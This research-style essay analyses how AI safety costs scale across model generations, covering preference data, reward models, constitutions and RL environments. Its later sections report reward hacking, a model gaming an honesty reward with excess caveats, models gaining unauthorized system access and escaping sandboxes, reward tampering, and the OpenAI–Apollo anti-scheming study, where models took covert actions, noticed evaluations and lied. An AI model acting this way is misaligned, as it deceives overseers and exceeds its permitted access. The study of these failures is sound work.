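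This is weak evidence about the cost of safety, though. A company may hire more or fewer people than a new generation of safety assets requires. Pay has probably also risen at companies whose value has grown so quickly, which would raise *h*.

Budget growth may also slow. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. One laboratory can grow faster for a time by buying a larger part of the supply, but all of them together can't for long. With *g* at 2.5 and *h* at 2.4, the share in the example would barely decline, at 5.8%, 5.6% and 5.4% over three generations. In dollars, budgets might grow even more slowly, because newer chips usually deliver more computing for the same money. The fixed-cost argument therefore depends on both very fast budget growth and slow growth in safety costs. Both conditions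 were easier to meet between 2023 and 2026 than they may be later.

### More frequent releases

A laboratory that releases new generations more often has to rebuild its safety assets more often, so safety takes a larger share of its budget, though the share still falls each year. Suppose the laboratory in the example releases two generations a year instead of one, and half of the assets need rebuilding each time. Its budget still grows fourfold a year and the cost of a rebuild still doubles, but each year's budget now covers two rebuilds. Ignoring price changes within the year, safety takes 6%, 3.5% and 2.25% of the annual budget over three years, compared with 3.5%, 2.25% and 1.6% with one generation a year. With four generations a year, the figures are 11%, 6% and 3.5%.

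This assumes that half the assets still need replacing with each generation, even though each step between models is smaller. If a smaller step means that only a quarter need rebuilding, two generations a year cost the same as one. But some costs don't shrink with the step. A round of testing by outside experts might cost as much for a modest improvement as for a large one, so a laboratory that pays for it at every release would spend twice as much on it if it released twice as often.

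It can also be hard to tell which releases to count. Anthropic released two models in September 2026, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and Tom's Hardware reports that the company said both were cheaper and more efficient. A model that mainly does the same work more cheaply may need few new safety assets.

Anyone who uses the formula for single releases also has to convert the annual growth factors to per-generation ones. If annual budgets grow fourfold and there are two generations a year, *g* is 2 per generation, and an *h* of 2 per year becomes about 1.4. Using the annual factors for each release would make the share appear to fall twice as fast as it does.

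### A requirement that changes with capability

So far *h* has been a constant. In Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions*, it can vary with the level of capability. Both axes of his graph show total investment to date, including research and the cost of applying it. He also redraws the graph on logarithmic scales, where each step along an axis multiplies the amount, and a constant safety share becomes a 45-degree line.

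The rebuilding term in the formula is also a straight line on this graph, with a slope of log *h* ÷ log *g*. With *g* = 4, the slope is 0.5 if *h* is 2 and 1 if *h* is 4. Cotton-Barratt's curve can bend, with a slope above 1 while new capabilities create safety problems faster than budgets grow, and below 1 once researchers have solved most of those problems. This produces the peak he expects in the required share. He also allows for several peaks, or none if researchers finish the safety work before they work on making the technology more efficient.

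A numerical example shows why the peak matters for planning. The developer with *h* = 2 needs a share of 3.5% in the first new generation. If the next generation is the first whose work people can't easily check, and the cost of rebuilding therefore jumps eightfold, the required share rises to 6%. A developer that had expected the earlier trend to continue would have set aside 2.25%, well under half of what it needs. If rebuilding costs then go back to doubling, the required share returns to 3.5%. The average over the three generations would look moderate, but the developer would still have been short of money for safety in the second.

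Cotton-Barratt also replaces the single curve with a set of contours, one for each level of risk a society is willing to accept. Where people understand a problem well and extra safety mostly means extra redundancy, the contours lie close together. He thinks they may be far apart for AI, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. A fall in a laboratory's safety share is therefore hard to interpret, because the laboratory may need less safety work than before or may have moved to a riskier contour.

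Cotton-Barratt offers the framework as a way of thinking, without data, and it assumes that each level of capability has a definable required investment. Testing it would take repeated measurements of how much effort brings successive models down to the same level of risk. The closest evidence so far is Leike's report that simple interventions still steer current models well, which fits a flat stretch of the curve but can't show whether a steep stretch comes later.

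### Learning that depends on the share

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which the share itself determines how fast safety research progresses. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers one laboratory during an 18-month "takeoff period", in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. The laboratory divides its computing between capability research (50% in the starting case), safety research (5%) and customers (45%). Total computing doubles every six months, so it grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending does.

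Safety research builds up knowledge, and knowledge reduces the risk of losing control of the AI at every later date. If *u* is the percentage of computing that goes to safety research, the speed of learning relative to the starting case is

½ + ½ × √(*u* ÷ 5).

Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing, because the laboratory also learns from studying models it has already released. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. The formula doesn't include the amount of computing, so a laboratory that keeps safety at 5% learns no faster after a year, even though it then uses four times as much computing for safety.

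This assumption reverses the fixed-cost argument. Each year, a safety research programme that always uses the same amount of computing takes a smaller share and, in Gan's model, the laboratory learns less from it. Gan doesn't let the share drop below 5%, but putting 0.13% into the formula gives 58% of the original speed, nearly all from the half that needs no computing.

In Gan's main case, knowledge never becomes obsolete and works equally well on stronger models, so its replacement fraction is zero. Even a laboratory that reuses everything it has learned can still need a steady share of computing to keep learning at the same speed. Spreading the cost of old assets over more models does not lower the cost of solving the next problem.

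Even so, the best safety share in this model falls over time. Gan looks for the plan that reduces risk the most while taking about two months' worth of service from customers. A constant safety share can rise to 14.8% if all the extra computing comes from customers, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. A plan that starts with more than a third of computing in safety and reaches the 5% minimum halfway through the development of capabilities lowers it to 51%. Starting high works better because early safety knowledge protects for longer and because computing becomes more valuable to customers as the models improve. The share in this plan falls because the laboratory did the safety work early, not because safety spending stood still.

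The result also depends on the danger ending with the takeoff period. And if the productivity of safety research grew by more than a factor of about three over that period as models improved, waiting could be better.

Gan's model also helps with a cost that accounting shares leave out. A chip that runs a safety experiment can't serve a customer at the same time, and Anthropic told investors that demand had exceeded its available computing. According to Tom's Hardware, it earned $16.29 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 with $2.38 billion of computing for customers, or almost $7 for each dollar of computing. The last dollar of computing surely brings in less than the average one, but moving it to safety could still cost several dollars in lost revenue.

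Taking the computing from capability research avoids that loss but delays better models. In Gan's starting case, each percentage point taken from capability research delays the end of the takeoff period by about three days. It also reduces risk by a quarter more than a point taken from customers, because knowledge has longer to accumulate before each new level of capability. Taking the computing from customers still causes a smaller loss overall if they can use all the computing that becomes free when the period ends. This reverses once capability research uses more than about 64% of computing, because each point then has less effect on its speed. Gan notes that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, which suggests taking the computing from capability research. That conclusion is fragile, because excluding free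 access lowers the figure to about 66%, which still includes the company's own everyday use of Claude, so the true research share could be below 64%.

The evidence behind the model is thin. The 75% risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes the results as conditional on such judgments. Gan also assumes the starting shares, although 5% for safety is close to the roughly 6% of research computing that Anthropic reported for one week in 2026. No measurements support the learning formula. Gan tests 13 versions of how safety research might work, including some in which it benefits from the total amount of computing. In the ten where safety research doesn't also advance capabilities, a fixed plan chosen in advance comes within 0.15 percentage points of the best plan of the same kind. This makes the advice on dividing computing more robust,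 but it doesn't settle whether the share or the amount drives learning.

That question matters more for the cost of safety. If learning depended on the amount of computing, a laboratory could keep learning at the same speed with the same amount each year, and the share could fall fourfold annually, as the fixed-cost argument predicts. The answer probably differs between kinds of safety work. Experiments that have to run on the newest model become more expensive as that model grows, as the InstructGPT training runs would have, so the same number of experiments takes a similar share of a larger budget. The cost of research on small models, or of writing a set of test questions, does not depend on the size of the newest model.

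## Preference data and written principles

The prompts in a preference dataset and the instructions for the people comparing outputs cost the same regardless of the newest model's size. But the outputs come from a particular model, and each new generation of models produces outputs that resemble them less. A developer that keeps the whole dataset may therefore still have to pay to replace much of it.

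When Meta built the chat models described in *Llama 2* (2023), an annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, chose the better one and marked how much better it was on a four-step scale. Meta collected comparisons for helpfulness and safety separately, each with its own guidelines, and trained a reward model for each. A reward model started as a copy of the chat model, with a new final layer that outputs a single score instead of predicting the next word. For a prompt *x*, a chosen answer *c* and a rejected answer *d*, training minimises

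−log σ(*r*(*x*, *c*) − *r*(*x*, *d*)),

where *r* is the score and σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The result is small when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one.

Some developers now skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the main model to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. With either method, the developer can try to reuse the prompts, guidelines and comparisons for later models, and with RLHF, the trained reward model as well.

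### How quickly comparisons age

A reward model learns from the answers in its training data. As the chat model improves, its answers change, and the reward model has to score text unlike its training data. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions. Meta gathered fresh comparisons before each round because the reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" without them, but didn't report by how much.

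Anthropic tested the value of fresh comparisons directly in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It trained two 52-billion-parameter models with the same settings, each on about 44,000 comparisons. The first model's comparisons were mostly of outputs from early models. The second's were split evenly between that early data, comparisons of outputs that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and comparisons of outputs from newer RLHF models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. Because a third of its data was still old, the test supports replacing some old comparisons with fresh ones, but not all of them.

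*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent figures. It describes how Meta repeatedly updated the models behind its social chat characters. Meta retrained its reward model each time a new batch of comparisons arrived, then tested every version on every batch. The table shows how often each version picked the answer annotators preferred, where guessing would give 50%.

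| Reward model trained on data up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model lost most of its advantage over guessing within a month. Its accuracy fell from 60.8% to about 50% in conversations that annotators held with the characters themselves. Meta was refining models derived from Llama 3.1, so comparisons can become outdated this quickly without a new model generation. But the product was changing too, and Meta was training for user engagement, which may shift faster than judgments about safety.

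Keeping old batches of preference data in its training data did no harm at Meta, which Nie and colleagues attribute to labeling guidelines that Meta had deliberately kept almost constant. Old prompts were less useful than recent ones. When Meta trained the same model on prompts from its latest version's traffic instead of earlier traffic, one measure of engagement rose by 10.6% and another by 1.6%.

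### Old answers against the model's own

Researchers call comparisons of an older or different model's outputs off-policy data. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) measured how such data affects a reward model. The researchers wanted to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and used a strong existing reward model in place of human judges. They built five training sets with different proportions of Pythia's own answers and took the rest from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by many other models.

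The reward model trained on none of Pythia's answers was right 76.2% of the time on UltraFeedback but only 58.7% of the time on Pythia's outputs. Training only on Pythia's answers raised accuracy on Pythia's outputs to 66.0%. Training on half of each kind of data achieved nearly three-quarters of that gain, with 64.0% accuracy on Pythia's outputs and 75.8% on UltraFeedback. So the developer could have kept half of the old data with little loss of accuracy.

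A reward model's scores can become less varied as well as less accurate. The reward model trained without Pythia's answers gave Pythia's outputs scores with half the variance. If a reward model gives everything the new model writes nearly the same score, training is slow, even if the ranking is perfect.

For DPO, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) argued for training on a model's own outputs, but later results are mixed. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with the same prompts and the same automatic judge, varying only the source of the training answers. They scored each model by the percentage of its answers that a judge preferred to reference answers on the AlpacaEval 2.0 test, adjusted for length.

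| Model | Before | Change with older, off-policy answers | Change with its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

Llama-3, which had already been through extensive post-training, gained three times as much from its own answers as from old ones. Zephyr, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, learned more from the old answers. After that first round, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own answers and 3.0 from more of the old data. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model benefits first from varied answers and later from better ones. This suggests that a developer with a freshly pretrained model can use an old dataset for the early part of preference training.

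Whether old or new answers work better also depends on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) reports that DPO on old answers and DPO on new ones gave almost the same overall results for two 8-billion-parameter models. But for one of them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training on its own new answers scored 5.7 points higher on mathematics and 7.0 higher on coding, while training on old answers scored about 3 points higher on creative writing and recommendations. An even mix, with the same total number of comparisons, beat either source alone. Few safety questions have an answer that a program can check, so old data might work better for safety, but neither study tested safety separately.

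Old data can also fail completely under a standard method. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Amazon, where translators had corrected the output of older translation systems. The newer model already translated better than most of the corrected texts, but the corrections still held useful information about style. Standard DPO on this data produced no measurable gain. An adapted method stopped the model from imitating the old corrections and penalised it for drifting away from its own translations. This raised the share of passages that passed every quality check by 14.9 percentage points for Hindi and 4.6 for Turkish, although accuracy in Hindi fell by 5.4 points. Better algorithms can therefore recover some of the value of old data, but they take work to develop, and this result covers only translation.

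Other methods adapt the reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes retraining it with more weight on the old comparisons that most resemble the current model's output. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts an old reward model using new, unlabeled answers, and reports faster training on a test of when to comply with a request and when to refuse. If such methods work on frontier models, the developer would still have to generate new answers but could pay for fewer new labels.

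Meta's post-training process for Llama 3, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), fits most of this evidence. Meta ran six rounds of post-training, collected new comparisons in each, and made the prompts harder as the model improved. It trained the reward model on every comparison it had but used only the latest batches for DPO.

### Moving a reward model to a new model

A reward model is the cheapest part to copy, but it seems to transfer worst when used for reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used 17 reward models to train the same language model, Tulu 3 8B, with PPO. Most reasonably accurate reward models raised Tulu's average score over nine tests from 54.1 to about 60, roughly what DPO achieved. Results dropped sharply when the reward model had a different starting point from Tulu or had learned from a different set of prompts, and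 this happened with some of the most accurate reward models.

The mismatch was smaller than it sounds, because one of the unsuitable starting points, Llama 3.1 Instruct, comes from the same pretrained model as Tulu. A frontier model with new pretraining would probably differ more from its predecessor than Llama 3.1 Instruct does from Tulu, although nobody has published this test at frontier scale. Malik and colleagues advise developers to reuse the recipe for a good reward model rather than the trained model itself.

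Reward models transfer much better when they rank finished answers. In the same study, Tulu generated 16 answers to each question, and each of 113 reward models selected the highest-scoring one. A reward model's benchmark accuracy predicted the quality of its selections well, with a correlation of 0.87, and whether it shared an origin with Tulu mattered little. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) used a reward model updated on Llama-3's outputs for DPO training of Mistral-7B, a model from another company. Mistral scored up to 4.8 points higher than with the original reward model. Li and Khashabi likewise used a reward model based on Google's Gemma to label answers from Llama. Ranking is probably easier because the answers are fixed, whereas in PPO the model keeps changing and can learn to produce outputs that the reward model scores too highly.

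It is also hard to check cheaply whether an old reward model still works. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) finds that, among language models used as judges, the most accurate on a fixed test may not be the best to train with. Similarly, *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that two sizes of reward model did about equally well on preference tests but performed differently in reinforcement learning. A developer may have to pay for a trial training run to be sure.

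### Public datasets that have lasted

Even so, developers still use old public comparisons. Meta trained Llama 2's safety reward model on its own data plus all of Anthropic's roughly 44,000 public harmlessness comparisons, which were made on other models' outputs. Meta found no harm from the public data and thought it might help the reward model generalise.

UltraFeedback dates from 2023. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared public datasets and found that reward models trained on a version of UltraFeedback averaged 68.8% across seven benchmarks, while those trained on datasets that Ai2 assembled for its Olmo 2 models in 2024 and 2025 averaged 68.5–69.4%. The benchmarks measure the reward models' accuracy, so they don't show how well the data would work in reinforcement learning. Microsoft used UltraFeedback and another public dataset for the model in *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025),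 and reported that DPO improved the model's style of response without significantly damaging its abilities. Microsoft didn't compare these datasets with newer data, so the result shows only that the old data was good enough for a small model.

### Feedback from a written text

Comparisons can also go out of date because the developer changes what it wants. For its harmlessness data, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmful of two answers, so that they would explore the model's weaknesses. The data showed the model what to avoid but not what a good refusal looked like, and models learned to evade any sensitive question. Anthropic later wanted a model that would explain its objections. Training one with human comparisons would have required new instructions and tens of thousands of new labels.

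Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the harmlessness labels with about ten written principles, which they called a constitution. Their method has two stages:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful behaviour. The developer then gives it a randomly chosen principle and asks it to criticise its answer and rewrite it. After several rounds with different principles, the developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on the final versions.
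2. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model chooses the one that better fits a principle. These choices become a preference dataset. The developer adds human comparisons for helpfulness, trains a reward model on both and uses it for reinforcement learning.

The developer can keep the principles and prompts and use the newest model to regenerate all the critiques, revisions and harmlessness comparisons. The harmlessness data then stays on-policy, and changing the principles or prompts does not require new human labels. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to models trained on the earlier human labels for harmfulness.

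The same written principles may even become more useful as models grow. On a test of 438 comparisons, larger models were better at identifying the more helpful, honest or harmless answer. Bai and colleagues expected models larger than 52 billion parameters to match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. But the usefulness of the principles depends on the judging model keeping up with the model it supervises and being aligned itself. If the judge misreads a principle or has goals of its own, regenerating the data will reproduce the fault in every new model. The method also still used human labels for helpfulness, so it removed only part of the cost of labeling.

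Some later texts are much longer than ten principles, and laboratories revise them. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in May 2023 and replaced it with a far longer one in January 2026. OpenAI published its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, in May 2024. It released a major revision nine months later and has made several smaller ones since. Most of the cost of a revision is probably staff time and consultation. A developer that revises the text between model generations has to regenerate the data anyway.

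Some developers reuse existing work when they add norms. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) reports adding about 2,800 example answers and 5,400 comparisons to an existing Arabic–English training pipeline and reusing the rest.

### What has to be replaced

These results allow a rough estimate of the replacement fraction for each part, assuming that the developer keeps the dataset the same size.

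| Part | Replacement fraction per generation | How firm the estimate is |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 20–50% | Weak: old prompts still work, but newer and harder ones work better |
| Labeling guidelines | 0–20% | Weak: stable for months at Meta, but Anthropic's goals for refusals changed |
| Comparisons for a reward model | 50–70% | Moderate: several controlled tests, almost all on small models |
| Comparisons for DPO | 50–100% | Weak: an even mix worked best in one study, but Meta used only recent batches |
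| Trained reward model, for reinforcement learning | close to 100% | Moderate: consistent results, but none at frontier scale |
| Written principles | 0–30% | Weak: few revisions to count, and no measure of how much each cost |
| Data generated from the principles | close to 100% | Firm where the developer wants on-policy data, because only the new model can write it |

The range for reward-model comparisons comes from data mixes that beat or nearly matched the alternatives. Two-thirds of the data was newer in Anthropic's test, and half was new in the Pythia experiment. Nobody searched for the smallest refresh that would work. A developer that updates its model several times per generation, as Meta did, may also have to pay for several partial refreshes.

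Even so, the cost is small next to a frontier training budget. At Lambert's price of $5–20 per comparison, replacing 60% of a dataset the size of Llama 2's would cost about $4–17 million, or 0.4–1.7% of a $1 billion training run. The estimate includes the helpfulness data, which is partly a commercial expense.

But useful comparisons may become more expensive, because better models produce pairs of answers that are harder to tell apart. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators 81% of the time when they had marked one answer as significantly better, but only 55% when the difference was negligible. Anthropic's reward model was right 74% of the time on outputs from early models and 67% on those from its newest. Nie and colleagues found that comparisons labeled by one person were too noisy to show whether a reward model had improved, while those on which three people agreed showed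 a gain of about four points. If every comparison needed three annotators, the same refresh would cost about $13–50 million, or up to 5% of the run's cost.

AI feedback avoids most of that bill, but the computing power it needs grows with the model. Suppose a model writes 1.4 million pairs of 1,000-token answers, and a judge of the same size reads each pair and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Producing or reading a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one, so this would use roughly 0.02% of the computation for pretraining on 10 trillion tokens. Answers of 10,000 tokens, the length Olmo 3's reasoning model writes, would raise this to about 0.2%. The real figures would be higher because chips work less efficiently when they generate text, but the share would still be small.

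## Training environments, including those against scheming

A preference dataset becomes outdated because it stores an older model's answers. An RL environment stores a situation in which each new model generates its own on-policy data. This could make environments last longer than preference datasets, but developers pay for compute each time a model trains in one, and a more capable model can make an old environment useless or even harmful.

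### Parts and prices

An environment consists of the actions a model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and a simulated setting that determines what those actions do. Each task adds an instruction and a grader, which can be a program that runs tests or a language model with a list of criteria. For example, a task in a copy of Airbnb's website might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and the grader would check the answer.

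Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for an article Epoch AI published in January 2026. They report that one copy of an application can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one task because setting up a code repository is relatively cheap.

| Item | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
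| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | One interviewee of Barber and Denain |
| One task with its grader | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 | Several interviewees |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price | Two founders of environment companies |

OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies to develop ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its users. SemiAnalysis describes the copies as a one-time purchase that serves future models too, which makes them a good example of a fixed-cost asset. Three hundred copies at $20,000 each would cost $6 million. The training tasks cost far more, and the copies are likely to outlast them. If each copy had 300 tasks at $1,000 apiece, the copy would account for only 6% of the $320,000 spent on it and its tasks.

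Estimates of total spending vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. That would be at most about 8% of Anthropic's annualized spending in early 2026 on computing for training, research and internal use. The venture capital firm Wing VC, in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026), put Anthropic's actual spending on environments at tens of millions of dollars a year and expected it to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even fivefold growth from $50 million would bring it to only $250 million, a quarter of the $1 billion under discussion.

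Wing VC's estimate may have quickly become outdated. Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, reports that Halluminate sells environments for financial work to customers including four leading American laboratories. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, puts its annual revenue rate in the mid-eight figures (very roughly $50 million). If one small specialist earns that much, the laboratories' combined spending on environments is probably well into the hundreds of millions.

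Most of this money buys capability training, especially in coding and office work, and none of these sources gives a separate figure for safety. A developer can still use the same purchases for safety. For example, it could add a task to a copy of Slack it already owns, where the model can finish fastest by reading a private channel but the grader penalises doing so. The task would be the only extra purchase, so 2,000 safety tasks at $1,000 each would cost $2 million. Developers willing to share safety environments with competitors could also avoid paying for exclusive rights.

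### What each use costs

After buying a task, the developer has to pay for the model's attempts at it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimate this cost in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They wrote it for Mechanize, which builds and sells RL environments, so they have an interest in persuading laboratories to spend more on each task.

A common training method has the model attempt the same task many times, then reinforces whatever the more successful attempts did. Erdil and colleagues assume 64 attempts per task, the number DeepSeek used for R1, and 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million:

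- One attempt costs 500,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $7.50.
- One training run costs $7.50 × 64 = $480 per task.
- Five runs cost $480 × 5 = $2,400 per task.

The $15 is what xAI charged customers for output from Grok 4. Erdil and colleagues use this price to count lost revenue. But the price includes the seller's margin, so a laboratory with spare chips would pay less. If computing costs a third of the list price, the result falls to $160 per run and $800 over five runs.

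The figure of 500,000 tokens was a forecast for 2026. In August 2025, attempts at frontier tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens in Mechanize's experience. Erdil and colleagues multiplied this by five because Epoch AI had found that transcripts were growing fivefold a year. At 100,000 tokens, the cost would be $96 per run, or $480 for five runs.

Under all these assumptions, using a task costs about as much as buying one. The five uses include research runs, so a developer might make all five while working on a single model. A $1,000 task used in five runs adds $200 to the cost of each, compared with $480 for computing. Copying the task for a sixth run would be free, but training on it would cost another $480.

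The cost of use also grows with the amount of training. SemiAnalysis points out that harder tasks generally need more attempts, and Mechanize expects attempts to get longer. Suppose a developer trains on the 2,000 safety tasks above in five runs, for $4.8 million in computing. If attempts at the same tasks become five times longer for the next model and the price per token stays the same, the next five runs cost $24 million, even though the developer buys no new tasks. That fivefold increase slightly outpaces a training budget that quadruples. Safety tasks may not lengthen this quickly, since a model can decide within a few steps whether to break a rule, but reasoning models often think for a long time even about short tasks.

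Erdil and colleagues also predict that laboratories will raise spending on each task in proportion to the computing they use on it. They argue that data and computing complement each other, so it makes little sense to spend $2,400 on training with a $100 task that teaches the model badly. If they are right, even the purchase price of environments will grow in proportion to computing, so environments are not a fixed cost.

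The evidence so far is mixed. Erdil and colleagues expected prices of a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Five months later, most of Barber and Denain's sources still quoted $200 to $2,000. Barber and Denain expected spending on computing to far exceed spending on environments, and their interviewees described quality control as the main obstacle to making more tasks. Chips may be easier to buy in bulk than careful expert work, so the share spent on environments could fall simply because good ones are scarce.

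### Tasks that models solve

Training on a task works only while some of the model's attempts score better than others, so the model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted tasks with a success rate of at least 2–3%, and one said a developer might drop a task once the rate reached about 70%.

Environment makers therefore have to keep producing harder tasks. Wu told Shao that the complexity of Halluminate's environments has to roughly double every six to eight months to keep improving frontier models. Greater complexity means longer tasks, harder reasoning and more files. At that rate, complexity would grow by a factor of 2.8 to 4 a year, close to the recent growth in Anthropic's compute spending. If the cost of building an environment rose equally fast, the safety share would fall slowly or not at all. But cost could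 rise more slowly than complexity, since a company can reuse its software and expert network. Wu's figure is also a seller's estimate, and it applies to environments for capabilities, not safety.

Safety tasks can still be useful after a model has learned to pass them. A coding model that never deletes protected files learns nothing more from a task that tempts it to do so. But if the developer removes the task, later training on speed or persistence might bring the behaviour back, so it may be worth running the task occasionally. This uses computing power but requires no new design work.

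Developers can also use a model's successful attempts at tasks as examples in supervised training. According to SemiAnalysis, developers keep the logs of earlier runs and feed them into later stages of training. But these logs come from an older model, so they have some of the same limits as old preference data.

### Graders that models exploit

A model may also learn to earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In a coding environment, it might find the solution in a later version of the code if the developer forgot to remove that version. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said that achieving it took many rounds of checking. An environment that passes these checks may still not remain sound, because a stronger model may find a flaw that weaker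 ones missed.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how much repair existing environments needed in one year. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty, itself a safety measure, by piling on disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic had to change the environments before continuing training.

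By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the software around them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and required repaired ones to pass a new review before entering another training run. The 10% is a rough minimum for how much of an existing collection may need repair, although most of these environments were probably for capability training. It is a minimum because automated checks missed some flawed environments and human reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings.

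That summer, Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for pre-release models for several weeks after Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It built a classifier to detect models that probe or try to escape a training environment, and designed the classifier so that training wouldn't reward models for evading it. By August 31 most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments still needed manual review and others needed an improved classifier. The original tasks may have been reusable, but Anthropic had to pay for new containment and monitoring before it could use them safely.

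OpenAI had a similar problem with its Astra models, which it judged might have a critical level of cyber capability. It kept a significant number of training and evaluation workloads paused until it had moved them to more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment work. For both companies, a security standard that had been good enough for earlier models became inadequate when capabilities increased.

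Flawed environments can also teach models to misbehave, in addition to wasting computing power. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that it knew models could exploit. In simulations, the model broke out of its isolated computing environment, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations. Training on 80 exploitable environments together is an extreme case, but the result suggests that checking capability environments is also safety work. The number of checks grows with the number of environments, so this work is closer to a proportional cost than to a one-time investment.

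### The OpenAI and Apollo Research study

An environment can also stop working because the model recognises it as artificial. This matters most for training against scheming, where the model may learn to behave well only when it suspects a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming, published results from training OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini not to scheme. The researchers did not think current models could carry out the most worrying kinds of scheming, so they trained the models to avoid covert actions and tested for them. In a covert action, a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

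They prepared three main assets:

- **A written specification.** Its first rule prohibits covert actions and strategic deception, and others tell the model to report violations and to refuse a task if it can't follow the rules. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk about the study, puts the full text at half a page to a page.
- **Training environments.** These covered only one kind of covert action, secretly breaking a rule to finish a task. The right response was to refuse and escalate the conflict. Nearly identical environments contained a conflict that the model could resolve openly, so that it wouldn't learn to refuse everything.
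- **Test environments.** According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), different researchers built these independently. They comprised 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, and covered sabotage, deliberate underperformance and other behaviour that the training environments didn't include.

The researchers checked the training environments by running two agents in them, one instructed to always be honest and the other to always cheat. If the honest agent failed or the cheating agent didn't produce the expected misbehaviour, something was probably wrong with the task. The team also read many transcripts by hand, which Hobbhahn thinks reveals most problems. A simple fault, such as a missing file, could lead a model to make up the file's contents and look dishonest when it was partly confused.

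With these assets ready, the training took three steps:

1. The researchers collected attempts at the training tasks with the specification in the prompt. They kept those in which the model acted honestly and used the specification in its reasoning.
2. They fine-tuned the model on these attempts but removed the specification from the prompt, so that the model would learn to recall and apply it unaided.
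3. They continued with reinforcement learning on similar environments and rewarded only the model's actions. Rewarding its reasoning as well could have taught it to write whatever the grader wanted to see.

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) gives the results on the test environments:

| Measure | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
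|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Explicit reasoning about being evaluated | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

The roughly thirtyfold fall in covert actions is impressive because the models had practised on only one kind of covert action. Hobbhahn says the team counted only cases where the model's reasoning made the deception unambiguous, and that a looser count would have about doubled the rates. In the cases that remained after training, the models sometimes ignored the specification or cited it and lied anyway. Very occasionally they invented a rule that permitted the lie.

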